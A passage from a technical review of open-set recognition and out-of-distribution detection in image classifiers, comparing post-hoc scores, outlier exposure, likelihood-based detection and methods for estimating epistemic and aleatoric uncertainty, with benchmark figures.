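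In the original experiments, the EVM roughly matched the best earlier method on letter recognition while storing about a tenth as many points. On ImageNet, it started with 50 known classes and learned 150 more in stages. At every stage it clearly beat an older method that put a threshold on the distance to each class's mean. The reported ImageNet results did not include a comparison with the simplest alternative, an ordinary softmax network with a threshold. SAIL-ON teams later used the Weibull fit in agents.

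### Does a better classifier do the same job?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that many specialized methods had looked good only because the ordinary classifier they were compared with was poor. Much of the literature had copied its baseline figures from a single source, which trained its networks for only 30 epochs (passes through the data). On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, that baseline had an AUROC of 0.577, not much better than guessing. Vaze and colleagues trained the same kind of network with standard improvements, none of them designed for unknown classes.

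| Training, with each row adding to the last | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, scored by highest probability | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| Scored by highest raw score instead | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random changes to training images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Gentler start, and targets short of full certainty | 84.2% | 0.830 |

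In Vaze and colleagues' comparison, the best specialized method had a published AUROC of 0.793 on this benchmark. Another leading method, ARPL+CS, reached 0.825 when they gave it the same improved training as the plain classifier. Averaged over six benchmarks, the AUROCs of ARPL+CS and the plain classifier differed by 0.0003.

Across the standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95. Some of this correlation comes from the choice of datasets, since handwritten digits are easy on both measures and TinyImageNet is hard on both. But the correlation was still 0.93 among training recipes on TinyImageNet alone. On ImageNet, across networks of many designs, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

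However, training choices can evidently improve the scores without making the classifier much more accurate. The last row of the table adds 0.048 to AUROC with a gain of only 1.7 points in accuracy, almost as much as an earlier step added with a gain of 13.4 points. Vaze and colleagues also noticed that the relationship between accuracy and AUROC seemed less clear at very high accuracy.

Their explanation is based on the length of the feature vector. During training, a network can reduce its loss on an easy image by making the features longer, which raises the correct score. On a hard image, longer features would increase the loss if the answer were wrong, so the network learns to keep them short. Images of unknown classes tend to resemble the hard ones and also get short features. The highest raw score reflects feature length, but softmax removes much of that information.

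An accurate classifier may not detect unknown classes well, even if a specialized method does little better. A ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet had an AUROC of only 0.728 on unknown classes chosen to resemble the known ones, and a version fine-tuned with the specialized ARPL method reached 0.740.

### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found

Vaze and colleagues applied their improved training to competing methods newer than OpenMax and the EVM. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), a group that includes OpenMax and EVM developers Boult and Scheirer, concede in *COSTARR* that neither of those two methods did much better in experiments than a good closed-set classifier.

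Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, combined five ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its output. With ordinary training, scoring methods that account for feature length, such as the highest raw score, did better than those that do not, which include OpenMax and the highest softmax probability. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), OpenMax did slightly worse than softmax on African animals (0.925 against 0.931) and slightly better on Swedish ones (0.916 against 0.912).

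OpenMax can also do clearly worse than a plain similarity score. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) compared ways of telling whether a cow was in a database, and OpenMax fell nearly eight points behind such a score at one setting. Tuning may explain some of the variation in its results. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026), which applies open-set methods to recognizing radio devices, warns that OpenMax depends heavily on settings such as tail size.

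The choice of network can matter much more than the choice of score. *Open Horizons* (2025) tried four scores on each of three pretrained networks. AUROC ranged from 0.481 to 0.646 with ResNet-50, and from 0.845 to 0.880 with CLIP, an image-and-text model. Part of CLIP's lead may come from pictures of the "unknown" classes in its enormous training set. Vaze and colleagues raised the same concern about one of their own networks, which had detected unknown classes better than its accuracy predicted.

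Classifiers that are weak on known classes also tend to be poor at rejecting unknown ones. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a network that sorted brain recordings by seizure type was right only 55% to 74% of the time, depending on which type the researchers left out. Two simple scores reached AUROCs of just 0.551 and 0.642 on unknown types, and the study concludes that the classifier limits how well any added score can work. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) also found that classification of known classes and rejection of unknown ones improve together, in networks that learn to recognize human actions from a few videos.

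Rabinowitz and colleagues nevertheless argue that a good classifier discards useful evidence. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, and for any given class many of the weights are close to zero, so unusual activity in those features barely affects the raw score. For one ImageNet class, the average raw score was 8.96 for images that belonged to it and 8.14 for the unknown images most confidently mistaken for it. Their scoring method, COSTARR, also compares the features with the class average, both before and after the weighting. Its averages for the two groups were 0.647 and 0.369, a much wider gap relative to the size of the scores. They report significant improvements over earlier scoring methods on five network designs.

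They also dispute that unknown images reliably have shorter features. PostMax, a 2024 method, divides the highest raw score by the length of the features, on the assumption that unknown images have longer ones. Vaze and colleagues observed the opposite, and in the cattle study, too, the average length was 22.7 for known animals and 19.6 for unknown ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern in either direction. A method that depends on such a pattern may not transfer between networks or datasets. In the wildlife comparison, PostMax had the best AUROC on African animals, 0.942, but only 0.806 on Swedish ones.

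Van den Bergh and colleagues studied another way to improve on the plain classifier, which is to include collected examples from outside the known classes in its training. Some methods train the network to produce short feature vectors or uncertain answers for these examples. This works very well on small benchmarks. But on ImageNet, where the collected examples can closely resemble known classes, it also shortens the feature vectors of those classes, which lowers accuracy on them and loses information that no score applied afterwards can recover.

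In their experiments, the old garbage class, a single extra output for all the collected examples, consistently beat the other training methods on small and large tests. It worked best with scores that take feature length into account. The objection that a garbage class contains only what somebody thought to collect still stands. In the ImageNet tests, the collected examples and the unknown classes came from the same set of photographs, so the classifier could still mistake a very different kind of unknown for a known class.

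## Scoring inputs with an already trained network

Vaze and colleagues showed how much a better classifier helps. Much of the research on OOD detection instead leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for a better number to compute from it. These numbers, called post-hoc scores, work on a network that somebody else has trained. They use the network's logits (its raw class scores, written z_i below), the feature vector h from which the last layer computes the logits, or both.

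### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the simplest post-hoc score, which is based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Suppose the animal classifier gives a horse the logits (9, 2, 1) and a zebra the logits (3, −4, −5). Each of the zebra's logits is 6 lower than the horse's, so the differences are the same and the MSP is 0.9988 for both, even though the horse's top logit is much higher.

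Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, the energy

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i).

The log-sum-exp is 9.00 for the horse and 3.00 for the zebra. Their energies are −9.00 and −3.00, so the zebra gets the higher novelty score. Log-sum-exp is never more than log K above the highest logit, where K is the number of classes, so energy usually ranks inputs much as the highest logit does.

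In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave one of those photographs a top probability of 1.0 and a house number from SVHN 0.99, but the log-sum-exps of their logits were 11.19 and 7.11. Scoring by energy instead of top probability lowered the average FPR95 over six out-of-distribution datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average and fell on two of the six datasets.

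Classifier training does not fully support Liu and colleagues' further argument that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Adding 6 to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its training loss, so a network can fit its training data well with almost any energies. Liu and colleagues do show that training tends to lower the energy of familiar images. Vaze and colleagues observed that familiar images get longer feature vectors, which may explain much of the energy score's success.

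ODIN, the method of *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), keeps the softmax probability but computes it differently. It first divides the logits by a temperature T:

p_i(x; T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

When T is large, the top probability is approximately (1/K)·(1 + (z_max − z̄)/T), where z̄ is the average logit. The score then depends on the top logit's lead over the average, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the lead over the closest rivals. For example, logits of (8, 6, −6) give a top probability of 0.88 at T = 1, and (4, 1, 1) give 0.91. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, because the leads over the average are 5.3 and 2. Temperature doesn't help separate the horse from the zebra, because both have a lead of 5.

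ODIN then changes the image slightly and runs the network again:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_i p_i(x; T)).

Input preprocessing changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the network's top class probability. This probability usually rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

Both T and ε need tuning. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 when it tested ODIN. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original procedure tried 21 values of ε on an even mix of familiar and foreign images, and repeated the search for every foreign dataset in the benchmark. A detector in use has no samples of the foreign inputs it will meet, so ODIN's early results were too favourable.

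### Distances between features

Other scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud around a class mean μ_c. All the clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

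M(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar inputs vary along it. Suppose horses have two uncorrelated features with a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A pale horse lies at (4, 0) and a zebra at (0, 2). Their Euclidean distances from the mean are 4 and 2, but their Mahalanobis distances are 4/3 ≈ 1.33 and 2/0.5 = 4. The zebra is further away by Mahalanobis distance because hardly any horses differ from the average by 2 on the second feature, while many differ by 4 on the first.

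Lee and colleagues tested this score on a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the foreign data. The plain version had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than MSP's 67.5% but far behind ODIN's 13.5%. Adding an ODIN-style change to the image alone lowered it to 7.7%, combining distances from several layers of the network alone lowered it to 8.6%, and doing both lowered it to 3.6%. Most of the improvement over MSP in this test therefore came from the additions.

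Using several layers doesn't help every network. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven kinds of pretrained vision model and found that the last layer was usually the best single layer. Averaging scores from a few well-chosen layers helped versions of CLIP but made little difference to transformers trained on labelled images. For one CLIP model, their method lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7% but raised FPR95 on one of the four foreign datasets from 37.4% to 45.6%.

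Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, object to the Gaussian assumption. They ran a statistical test of normality on the features, and every class failed it. With thousands of images per class, such a test also picks up harmless departures, so the failure alone doesn't discredit the Mahalanobis score. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, z = h/‖h‖, and measures the distance from the new input z* to its k-th nearest training point:

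r_k(z*) = ‖z* − z_(k)‖.

With k = 1, one odd training image could make a foreign input look familiar, so the CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50. Averaged over five foreign datasets, FPR95 was 29.2% for nearest neighbours, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 38.0% for energy and 57.7% for MSP. The results varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis distance missed only 9.2% of house numbers, against 28.0% for nearest neighbours, but it missed 83.5% of photographs of places, against 47.8%.

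Scaling to length 1 removes feature length, which energy depends on, so distances and logits can supply different evidence. ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines the two. The features of familiar images vary mainly along a limited set of directions, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. ViM takes the part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions, the residual r, and turns its length into an extra logit v = α‖r‖. The constant α makes v about as large as the top logit on average over the training images. The novelty score is the softmax probability of this extra logit:

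exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σ_i exp(z_i)).

If v is 4 for both animals in the first example, the horse scores 0.007 and the zebra 0.73. The score rises with v + E(x), so ViM in effect adds a scaled residual to the energy.

The scores differ a good deal in what they require.

| Score | Needed beforehand | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | Nothing | Almost none |
| ODIN | Values for T and ε | A gradient and a second pass through the network |
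| Mahalanobis | Class means and the inverse covariance matrix | A matrix calculation for the class distances |
| Nearest neighbour | The features of all training images | A search through those features |
| ViM | The PCA directions and α | One projection |

Storing the features of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, at 2,048 numbers each, takes about 10 gigabytes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) timed many methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* and list nearest-neighbour search among those that can increase running time by orders of magnitude. But Sun and colleagues, using a specialized search library, report speeds similar to those of other methods. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored features can expose the training data to privacy attacks.

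### Training on outliers

If the developer can retrain the network, examples of "other" data can improve these scores. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss, which Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, write as

L = L_ce(x_i) + α · KL(U ‖ p(x_o)).

The first term rewards correct labels for images x_i from the known classes. The second penalizes the network when its probabilities for an outlier x_o differ from the uniform distribution U. For a network trained to classify cats, dogs and trucks, the target for a picture of a school bus would be a probability of one third for each class.

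Liu and colleagues adapted outlier exposure to energy scores by penalizing familiar images with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average FPR95 from 33.0% without training on outliers to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. The limits also need tuning. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease photographs, set them from the energies of familiar and foreign validation images instead of reusing the published values.

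The objection to a garbage class applies here too, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark partly supports it. They made sure the outlier classes did not overlap with the test classes. For a CIFAR-100 network, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.883 on near OOD images, against 0.803 for MSP, but one of the two near OOD datasets closely resembled the outliers. On far OOD images, which did not closely resemble the outliers, outlier exposure reached 0.814, and several methods that use no outliers did better. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure did slightly worse than MSP on far OOD images, 0.890 against 0.901.

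Liu and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their test sets included textures and house numbers as well as ordinary scenes. Their training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge web collection. They removed the CIFAR images, but the collection may still have contained pictures like those in the tests. It is therefore unclear from the results whether the network learned to recognize unfamiliar images in general or had simply trained on a wide enough range of outliers.

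Wan and colleagues criticize the uniform target because it treats a school bus as equally similar to a truck and a cat. They replace it with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, this lowered FPR95 by 2.0 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and the 200-class ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was 0.6 points for near OOD images and 9.1 for far ones.

### Why likelihood can mislead

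A more direct approach is to train a density model, which estimates how likely an image is under the distribution of the training data. An image with low likelihood should be novel. In 2019, Nalisnick and co-authors reported that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so a likelihood threshold would have accepted the house numbers more readily.

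This happens partly because the house-number images vary less. Suppose a very simple density model treats the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 4. Apart from a constant, each value x adds −x²/8 to the log-likelihood. This term averages −0.5 per value for images like the training data, but only −0.125 for foreign images with the same mean and a variance of 1. Over 3,072 values, the foreign images' log-likelihood is higher by 1,152 on average, even though the model matches the training distribution perfectly.

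This happens because a region of high density can still hold very little probability. The model's single most likely image is uniform grey, yet the model would almost never generate anything close to it, because the region around that image is so small compared with the space of ordinary varied images. A related explanation is that likelihood depends mostly on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours, and hardly at all on which object the picture shows, so smooth pictures get high likelihoods whatever they contain.

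Several fixes follow from these explanations. Typicality tests flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low, but they miss an out-of-distribution image whose likelihood is normal. In 2020, Serrà and colleagues proposed correcting for simplicity by comparing the likelihood with the size of the compressed image. A smooth image of a house number compresses well, so the correction offsets its high likelihood. In 2019, Ren and colleagues divided the likelihood by that of a second model, which learns mainly the background because it is trained on corrupted images. This works only if the second model captures the irrelevant features without the relevant ones.

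One can also model features instead of pixels, as the Mahalanobis score does with its Gaussian clouds. Zhang and colleagues left density models of images out of their benchmark because these models were generally less competitive and nobody had shown that they worked at the scale of ImageNet. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, still consider them less reliable than scores from classifiers, citing the high likelihoods that density models assign to structurally simple images.

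### Which score works best

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on four benchmarks and found that no score performed best across settings. Each benchmark paired a familiar dataset with several near and far OOD datasets. They avoided the mistake in ODIN's tuning by choosing hyperparameters on validation images whose classes did not appear in the test. The table gives AUROCs for two of the benchmarks and includes ASH, a 2023 method that prunes and rescales the features before the network computes its logits.

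| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

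ASH ranks last on CIFAR-10 but first on ImageNet. Without its per-dataset tuning, ODIN scores below MSP in three of the four columns. On near OOD images from ImageNet, seven years of work on scores had improved AUROC by only 0.022 over MSP. Better training produced a larger gain. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each picture, raised ASH's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822.

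Zhang and colleagues ran a harder version of the test in which distorted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of known classes also count as familiar, like the horse at night but on a large scale. The near OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points, and MSP's fell to 0.608. Evidently the scores react to unusual appearance as well as to unknown classes, and the standard tests don't penalize them for it.

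The ranking also changes with the network. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ASH lost much of its advantage on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In 2026, Hassan and colleagues found a more extreme case when they compared scores on two ImageNet networks, Swin-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network), using five far OOD datasets. Energy beat MSP on ConvNeXt-B, with an average AUROC of 0.873 against 0.743, but did worse than MSP on Swin-B, with 0.625 against 0.818.

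A version of ASH scored 0.165 on Swin-B, far worse than guessing. Reversing its sign would give 0.835, slightly better than MSP, but nobody could know to reverse it without out-of-distribution images to test on.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern behind such reversals. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used four small or medium-sized image datasets as familiar data and sorted the foreign datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space. Instead of AUROC, they used measures that add up the risk of accepting a wrong answer over all thresholds. They then used a statistical test to identify groups of leading scores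 with no significant difference between them.

Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at catching mistakes on familiar images, on both the convolutional network and the transformer. On the convolutional network, energy and the highest logit did best on near OOD images. The best scores on far OOD images included CTM, which compares the direction of a feature vector with that of its class average, and fDBD, which uses distance to the boundaries between classes. On the transformer, no score was consistently best on near OOD images, and the best scores on far OOD images, including ViM, mostly measured how poorly PCA reconstructs the features.

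Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to cluster each class's features tightly around their mean and align that mean with the class's last-layer weights. Their measure of misalignment was 0.03 to 0.13 for the convolutional network and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. Comparing an input with class means makes more sense when the classes are compact and aligned. The evidence is correlational, since they didn't vary the degree of collapse directly.

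They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network from eight such measurements, without any OOD data. They fitted the predictor on one family of convolutional networks and applied it to another, where it proposed about eight of the 22 scores. The best score on this list came 55% to 80% closer to the best of all 22 than the strongest single fixed choice. But a list of eight has more chances to include a good score than a single choice does. Compared with random lists of the same size, the improvement was about 36% for near and middle OOD images and 65% for far ones.

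On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted lists did about as well as random ones. Choosing a score for such a network still requires testing several on out-of-distribution images, and the chosen score may not work as well on inputs unlike those images.

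## Estimating the model's own uncertainty

The scores in the last section come from a single trained network. But many networks can fit the same training data about equally well, and their outputs may differ on an input unlike anything in that data. Several methods use this disagreement, or an estimate of it, as a novelty score.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity that more data would not remove. Suppose the people who labelled the animal pictures had to choose one label for each photograph of a cat and a dog together, and chose each label about half the time. Even after training on a million such photographs, a classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of about 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a shortage of data, so more data would reduce it. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare traffic sign that appears in so few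 training images that a vehicle's detector may not learn it. More pictures of the sign would help in that case.

Only epistemic uncertainty should signal novelty, since a familiar picture can also be ambiguous. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores that mix epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty from ambiguity could separate ImageNet photographs containing objects of several known classes from photographs of unknown classes. Scores computed from the logits reached an AUROC of only about 0.6, because networks tend to be uncertain about both groups.

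*probly* (2026), a paper about a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes an example in which epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty behave as intended. A model kept learning from a stream of data as the inputs abruptly moved to an unfamiliar region. Its epistemic uncertainty jumped, then fell as it collected examples, while its aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisy.

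### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to separate the two kinds starts from entropy, H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Take M networks, called members, that give an input the class probabilities p_1 to p_M, and let p̄ be their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members estimates the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and it estimates the epistemic part. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Here are three cases with two members and two classes, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

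| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction and therefore the same total entropy. In the first, each member is fairly confident but they disagree, as might happen with an unfamiliar input. In the second, both are uncertain, as they should be about the cat and dog together. Mutual information distinguishes these cases. The last row could be an ordinary cat or a novel animal that both members misclassify as a cat, and the formula cannot distinguish the two.

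*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of disagreement on CIFAR-10, and mutual information was the best at detecting out-of-distribution images. One weaker measure was zero whenever the members chose the same class, even if they differed widely in confidence. According to the paper, the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

### Ensembles, dropout and distance-aware networks

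A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same design, each trained on the whole dataset from different random starting weights. At test time, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities for the input. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, computation and storage of one. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used ten networks in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* but found that five gave most of the benefit.

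Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Developers normally stop using it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout continues it at test time and runs the same input through the network repeatedly. Each pass uses a different selection of units and acts as one member of an ensemble. This saves training and storage but not computation at test time. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes per image, although the benefit tapered off beyond about five.

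The same idea works for a network that predicts a quantity, such as an agent's next position. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes a version in which each pass gives a mean and a variance. The variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. If two passes predict means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the epistemic estimate is 4 and the aleatoric estimate is 1.

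SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is a single network designed to become less certain as inputs get further from the training data. An ordinary network can map a novel input to nearly the same features as a very different training input, and no output layer could then recognize it as novel. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its input, this can also stop the block from squeezing inputs together. For example, if the corrections for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between those inputs, inputs 2 units apart come out between 1 and 3 units apart.

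SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance is low near the training points and rises towards a fixed limit far from them. High variance pulls the class probabilities closer together. The developer trains one network and stores a covariance matrix computed from the training features. Each test input then needs one forward pass and a calculation with that matrix.

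Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested whether preserving distances helps. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the target values from processes they had chosen, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. Estimates from a version of SNGP had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.38 for another network with a Gaussian process on top but no spectral normalization. Adding spectral normalization to four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features raised their correlations by about 0.10, but made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

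### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Most of these networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that such a network assigns some class a probability close to 1 if an input moves far enough in almost any direction.

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
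2. An input that moves outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's lead grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the logits at distance α are 0.5α + 1 for dog and 0.3α + 2 for horse. The difference is 0.2α − 1, so the probability of dog is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.99% at 50. Dividing the logits by a temperature makes the probability rise more slowly with distance, but it still approaches 100%.

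Hein and colleagues also multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values have a fixed range, so most of these inputs were no longer valid images, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when they forced the pixels back into the valid range, ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. Training the CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise raised its median factor to 45.3 but didn't prevent it from reaching 99.9% confidence.

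Unlike ReLU networks, radial basis function networks become less confident far from the training data. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, so every logit approaches zero far from those points and the classes become equally likely. SNGP's output layer uses the same principle. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra class, and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

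### When ensemble members agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble of ReLU networks can still detect an input far from the training data if its members are confident in different classes, but it can miss the input if they all confidently choose the same one. For example, members trained to separate horses from cats and dogs can all rely on body shape without learning anything about stripes. They may then all label a zebra a horse with high confidence, which gives low total entropy and almost no mutual information.

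Li and colleagues found this sort of gap in a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A different random start would not have changed the training objective, which did not require the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, points out that ensemble members are not statistically independent because they share training data. Adding members doesn't fix this. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used several output heads of a text classifier as an ensemble. Heads with identical settings converged on similar predictions, and five heads with varied settings gave a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty than fifteen with identical settings.

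### Calibration under shift

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known test of how well models stay calibrated when the images change but the classes do not. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The methods they compared included temperature scaling, which sets the softmax temperature using undistorted validation images. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the distorted test sets.

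| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the single network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 29 points or more. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. The ensemble was the most robust. Its larger size wasn't the only reason, because doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve calibration under medium or strong distortion.

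Even so, every method got worse as distortion increased. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

### Can the two kinds be separated in practice?

If the epistemic estimate also rises with noise, a detector will raise false alarms on ambiguous familiar inputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the epistemic and aleatoric estimates were usually highly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), a study of object tracking, reports correlations below 0.1 as evidence that its method separates the two.

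A correlation between a method's estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't prove that it fails to separate them, because the true quantities can be correlated too. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* notes that noisy cases are often rare in the training data. Wizgall and colleagues knew the true values, so they could compare the correlations. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that remained plausible given the data, its average rank correlation with aleatoric uncertainty was 0.42. The estimates from an ensemble (0.36), SNGP (0.46) and dropout (0.50) had correlations fairly close to this. A method based on boosted decision trees had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates ranked cases the same way. Under a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty that also counts the model's systematic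 errors, nearly all the methods produced estimates that were too strongly correlated.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the correlation between estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to the usual practice of deriving both from the same predictions. It instead trains one part of the network to predict reducible errors and another to predict ambiguity in the labels. This substantially lowered the correlation on five benchmarks without hurting predictive performance.

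### Do epistemic estimates track novelty?

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect epistemic estimate would be the wrong score for detecting novelty. Enough familiar data leaves almost no uncertainty about a model's parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty nearly vanishes even though novel inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty only in its last layer. As its training data grew, it became worse at detecting out-of-distribution images and approached the performance of a network with no epistemic estimate.

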